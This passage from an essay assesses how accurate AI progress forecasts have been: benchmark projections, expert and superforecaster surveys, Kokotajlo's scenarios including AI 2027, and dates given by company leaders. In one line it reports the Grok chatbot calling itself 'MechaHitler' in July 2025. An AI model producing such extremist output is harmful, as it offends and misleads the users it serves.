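The first forecaster expects the score to reach 50% after 24 years, and the second after about five and a half. If the odds grow steadily, the straight-line forecast is more than 18 years too late. Todd says he made a similar mistake when he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Some of the panel's experts also measured progress in points. One noted that scores had risen about five points every couple of months but expected the jumps to grow as scores approached 50%. Others thought, when the best score was 19%, that the fastest progress was over.

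This mistake doesn't explain every late forecast. Hypermind's forecasters expected scores on the MATH benchmark to rise from 12.7% in 2022 to just over 50% in 2025, which means the odds of a correct answer would almost double every year. They were right that scores would accelerate but underestimated the pace, as the odds rose about 14-fold in the first ten months.

FrontierMath is similar. If we take o3's 18.7% as the score for the end of 2024, the score rose to 40.7% during 2025 and the odds of a correct answer tripled. Extending the rise in points gives 63% for the end of 2026, and extending the growth in odds gives 67%, since the two methods differ little in the middle of the scale. Both are well below 94%. Errors in the first version may explain much of the gap. If models could get no credit for the 42% of problems with errors, the highest possible score was 58%, and a score of 40.7%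 meant solving about 70% of the sound problems. Adjusting both scores this way and extending the growth in odds gives 92% for the end of 2026. The true effect was probably smaller, since some of the flawed problems may still have had correct answers.

Projecting from growth in the odds of success can also overestimate progress. The respondents who forecast a score of 88% on SWE-Bench Verified expected the odds to nearly triple in a year, but the odds rose by only two-thirds.

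### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In the persuasion tournament, experts clearly beat superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Experts tended to expect more progress in their own fields than superforecasters did. Climate experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Because experts' greater optimism made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, their better record on AI may owe more to the field's rapid progress than to better judgment.

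Superforecasters' caution is useful on most short-range political questions, because little usually changes, but it worked poorly on AI benchmarks. Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts and in some cases past them. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their median year for AGI is now 2047, against the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups consider 80% likely. The persuasion tournament will offer another test in 2030, since its experts gave a 9% chance that AGI would exist by then and its superforecasters gave 1%.

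The public forecasts less accurately than either group. In the persuasion tournament, educated members of the public scored the same across all subjects as a participant at the 3rd percentile. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. On FrontierMath, the public therefore expected progress to come even later than the experts did.

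Expectations of how fast AI will advance seem to differ little by profession. *Introducing LEAP* compared computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry in 408 pairs of forecasts. The difference was significant in 32 pairs, or about 8%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate.

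### Do benchmarks overstate useful progress?

A skeptic could object that high scores are weak evidence of useful work, because companies train their models to do well on tests. FrontierMath gives this objection some support. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Models can also sometimes guess an answer by an informal argument without proving it.

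The objection has become hard to sustain in mathematics. Anthropic's model had the top score on the second version of FrontierMath in June 2026 without the special access OpenAI had, and AI has since solved famous open problems whose answers nobody could have leaked. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

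Commercial use has also grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Some of the revenue may come from experiments that customers later drop, but customers are unlikely to increase their spending this quickly on a product that is only good at tests.

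The objection is stronger for the economy as a whole. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Real jobs also differ from benchmark tasks. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench gives a model one well-defined task and quick feedback, whereas an AI researcher works on several problems at once in a codebase with millions of lines. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that if AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, it would tell them little about whether AI could speed up research, partly because many already expected that result by 2027. They took month-long projects more seriously. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects of that length, the median expert would give a 20.5% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple, and the median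 superforecaster 18%.

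## Company leaders' dates and published scenarios, 2021 to 2026

A scenario is a connected story covering several years, whereas tournament forecasters estimate one number at a time. The story format helps readers judge whether the parts fit together, but scenarios usually come without probabilities. The best-known AI scenarios come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project. Over the same period, heads of AI companies gave dates in interviews and blog posts, and unlike most tournament forecasters, they tended to be too early.

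### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each later year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened. He fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story. The table draws mainly on *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), in which Collier goes through the scenario with him.

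| Year | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic | Right: ChatGPT came out that November |
| 2023 | Revenue repays the cost of training within about a year | Roughly right for OpenAI |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | Too late: US controls began in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
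| 2025 | Companies make models work longer on an answer instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Too late: Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was a machine |
| 2026 | AI assistants do work that people pay for | Right |
| 2026 | World economic growth has not sped up | Right so far |
| 2026 | The internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |

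Kokotajlo got the order of the technical steps right. He expected models that predict text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work in groups that check one another's output. He told Collier that he just kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he was lucky to get the exact years. He expected companies to build agents by training language models on games, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research instead.

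Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that his worst misses were about politics and culture. Trends in computing did not help him predict either. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and a separate "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems. He also mentioned in passing that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election.

He underestimated some technical progress. He assumed that by 2025 training a large model would take a tenth of the computation it had taken in 2020, but rates that researchers later measured imply less than a two-hundredth. He also predicted that in 2023 driverless cars would not "seem to be happening anytime soon", although Waymo had opened its Phoenix service the year before he wrote.

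Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said Kokotajlo "got it all right," before listing some exceptions. Its author, Scott Alexander, had by then co-written Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he was not a neutral judge. A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in every part. If it makes 20 independent claims and each is 70% likely, about 14 will come true on average, and the chance that all 20 do is below 0.1%. By that standard, Kokotajlo did very well on technology and poorly on politics. He gave no probabilities, so his scenario has no Brier score. It is also famous partly because it held up, which makes it a poor guide to how accurate such scenarios usually are.

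### AI 2027

On April 3, 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a longer scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. In 2026 they automate a good deal of programming, and China's government brings the country's AI companies together. During 2027 AI takes over all programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any person's.

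| Measure | In the scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
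| China centralizes its AI work | Mid-2026 | Had not happened by December 2026 |

The descriptions of 2025 were mostly accurate. Companies advertised agents that could order a meal or book a trip, but few people used them, while programmers quickly adopted coding agents. One prediction, that chatbots would no longer behave as outrageously without prompting as some had in 2023 and 2024, is doubtful. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it.

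To combine the numerical results, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, converted each one into a pace:

pace = (time the scenario allowed for a change) / (time the change took)

If a change was forecast to take nine months and takes twelve, the pace is 9/12, or 0.75. For a change that is still incomplete, the pace is the time it took to reach today's value in the scenario, divided by the time that has actually passed. For example, the scenario had the SWE-Bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. If the forecast rise is treated as a straight line, it would have passed 74.5% after about a fifth of the time, so the pace was about 0.2. The pace for revenue was slightly above 1.

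In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They averaged across categories because seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, had found progress about one month behind the scenario after six months, a pace of roughly 83%.

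Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of this increase may come from a change in which forecasts they counted. By August they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, where the scenario had done badly, and some forecasts about computing power, where it had done better.

The scenario's decisive year, 2027, starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, that period instead runs from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it later still, to mid-2028 through mid-2030, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in the coming years.

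### The most likely year and the median

Many readers thought Kokotajlo and his co-authors were predicting superintelligence for 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

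Writing a scenario by choosing the most likely outcome at each step can make its dates even earlier. Suppose three advances have to happen in sequence, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the likelier outcome each time will predict a total of three years. But there is only a 22% chance that all three take one year each. The most likely total, which is also the median, is five years, with one advance taking three years.

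The forecasters' own median dates got later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In a September 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. The table shows the dates for an automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
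|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had continued the fast recent trend in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his guess for the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one year, though no measurement could have shown which figure was right.

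The medians also don't show how widely the two forecasters differed in confidence. In August Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070.

### Objections to the model

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped produce the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected fully capable AI programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. It argued that companies might prioritize selling products over racing to build AGI.

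A graph that Kokotajlo and colleagues shared also mistakenly showed a curve that the model could not produce. Time horizons were growing at only 66% of the pace of that curve, but at 104% of the pace of a corrected trajectory. The corrected trajectory requires an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, which is 20 times the six hours that Todd expected. Because the trajectory curves upward so steeply, even this gap might amount to a delay of only several months.

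By August the forecasters themselves saw "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to date an automated coder. They came to prefer a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

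log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,

and gives May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.6 months, the answer is November 2027. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast and the gain doubles every five months, it is about May 2029.

The starting figure is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times in April 2026, but people may overrate a tool they enjoy using. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. A later METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered these estimates too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part.

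Forecasts based on time horizons, programmer speed-ups and company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But he and his colleagues had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned toward dates they already believed. Since August their forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a missed date will not clearly count against the forecasts.

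### The November revision

In the scenario, AI makes software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February this speed-up was one of the worst-scoring measures, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. By November it appeared to be ahead of schedule.

METR had access to confidential company information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

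Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This can be ahead of schedule even though 1.7 is less than 1.9, because overall progress also depends on computing power. If software research accounts for half of progress and AI speeds up nothing else, software research must run 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

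Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, had been 2030.

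This is a large revision to base on evidence that outsiders can't check, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The revised dates also depend on the acceleration continuing.

### Three dates from company leaders

Company leaders usually give their dates in a sentence or two, which leaves room for argument about what would count as meeting them. The table shows scores for three well-known claims by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk.

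| Claim | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Too early | At most a year too early, at Anthropic |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Too early | Right for programming |
| Musk, March 2024: AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Too early | Right only for particular skills |

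Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Read strictly, the 90 percent forecast covered code everywhere, and it had not come true by its deadline of September 2025. A month after he spoke, the head of Google put AI's share of the company's new code at more than 30%, and the head of Microsoft estimated 20% to 30% for some of its projects. Few firms publish comparable figures, so the share for the whole industry is unknown.

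Anthropic reported in a securities filing in autumn 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The share may have passed 90% earlier, so Amodei's forecast was too early by a year or less at his own company. The figure covers only writing code, and engineers still direct and review the work.

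Altman wrote in a blog post that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did not change the output of companies in general that year. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year in September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, so some software companies were clearly getting value from it. Altman said only that this "may" happen, so his forecast would have been defensible even if none of this had happened.

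Musk made the boldest claim, writing in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human "next year". In 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, but some of the high school students scored higher. Even in late 2026 AI could not match people at everything. The forecast would be almost no test if it meant only that AI would beat every human at some task, since Deep Blue was already better than any human at chess in 1997.

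AI Forecast Ledger, which grades the "loudest" public predictions, marks all three claims as missed. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 had come true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. The site credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not run an AI company.

Most of the leaders' dates for general AI have not yet arrived. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years. Anthropic gave the earliest date, expecting what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers this prediction unlikely to come true. It gives the company some credit for making one, but asks for a more precise version with intermediate checkpoints.

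Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, and the rest as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would become less important.

### Were the leaders only a little too early?

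Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the progress made in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though in his view only slightly. He suggests that when they predict something will happen in six months, it is likely to take six to 18 months.

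The rule of tripling a forecast's timeline fits Amodei's claim about code if that claim covers only Anthropic, since the tripled period of 18 months from March 2025 ends in September 2026. Musk's claim that AI would surpass any human within about 21 months can't test the rule yet, because three times that period ends in the middle of 2029. The rule fails for his 2019 promise of a million robotaxis within about a year. It may work better for software than for machines that companies have to build and license.

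Todd's comparison has other limits. Members of the LEAP panel answered precise questions with numbers, while leaders chose what to predict and when to mention it. The comparison also covers a period of unusually fast progress, which makes anyone who tends to predict early dates look more accurate. Leaders also know about unreleased models and decide how their own staff will work, so Amodei's prediction about code was partly a plan.

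The claim that almost everyone else was too late also has exceptions. *AI 2027* was somewhat too early on most measures up to the summer of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast from biological anchors was too late on algorithms, wrote in *Planned Obsolescence* that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue. Her forecasts for 2026 support Todd better. In *Planned Obsolescence* that January, she named two tasks in each of five areas, one that she gave AI an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. By August she suspected that AI had already passed the limit she had set in mathematics, though the result was less clear than she first thought.

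### What leaders gain from early dates

Executives have commercial reasons to give early dates. Investors put more money into a company that seems close to a very valuable product, and researchers may prefer to work there. A missed date does an executive little harm if customers keep buying. Some leaders may also want to warn the public, and a near date makes their warning more urgent.

These motives make the forecasts weaker evidence, but not worthless. Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon, because if nobody at the companies believed in an early date, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Suppose executives would predict AGI by 2030 90% of the time if it were really coming by then, and 70% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought AGI by 2030 was 30% likely should move only to about 36% on hearing the prediction,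 but should drop to about 13% if the executives declined to make it.

Statements to investors deserve more weight than remarks in interviews because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing as stating that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI roughly doubling the earlier pace. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it. But the filing is also part of an effort to sell shares, and "may" does not commit the company to a firm prediction.

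AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. That is strong evidence against claims that agents had already changed the output of companies in general, but weaker evidence against claims about what AI can do in tests. It also doesn't contradict the scenarios, since Kokotajlo had expected no acceleration in growth by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion in annual revenue by July 2026, but that is only about a third of one percent of US GDP. Revenue could double again and still be hard to see in the national accounts.
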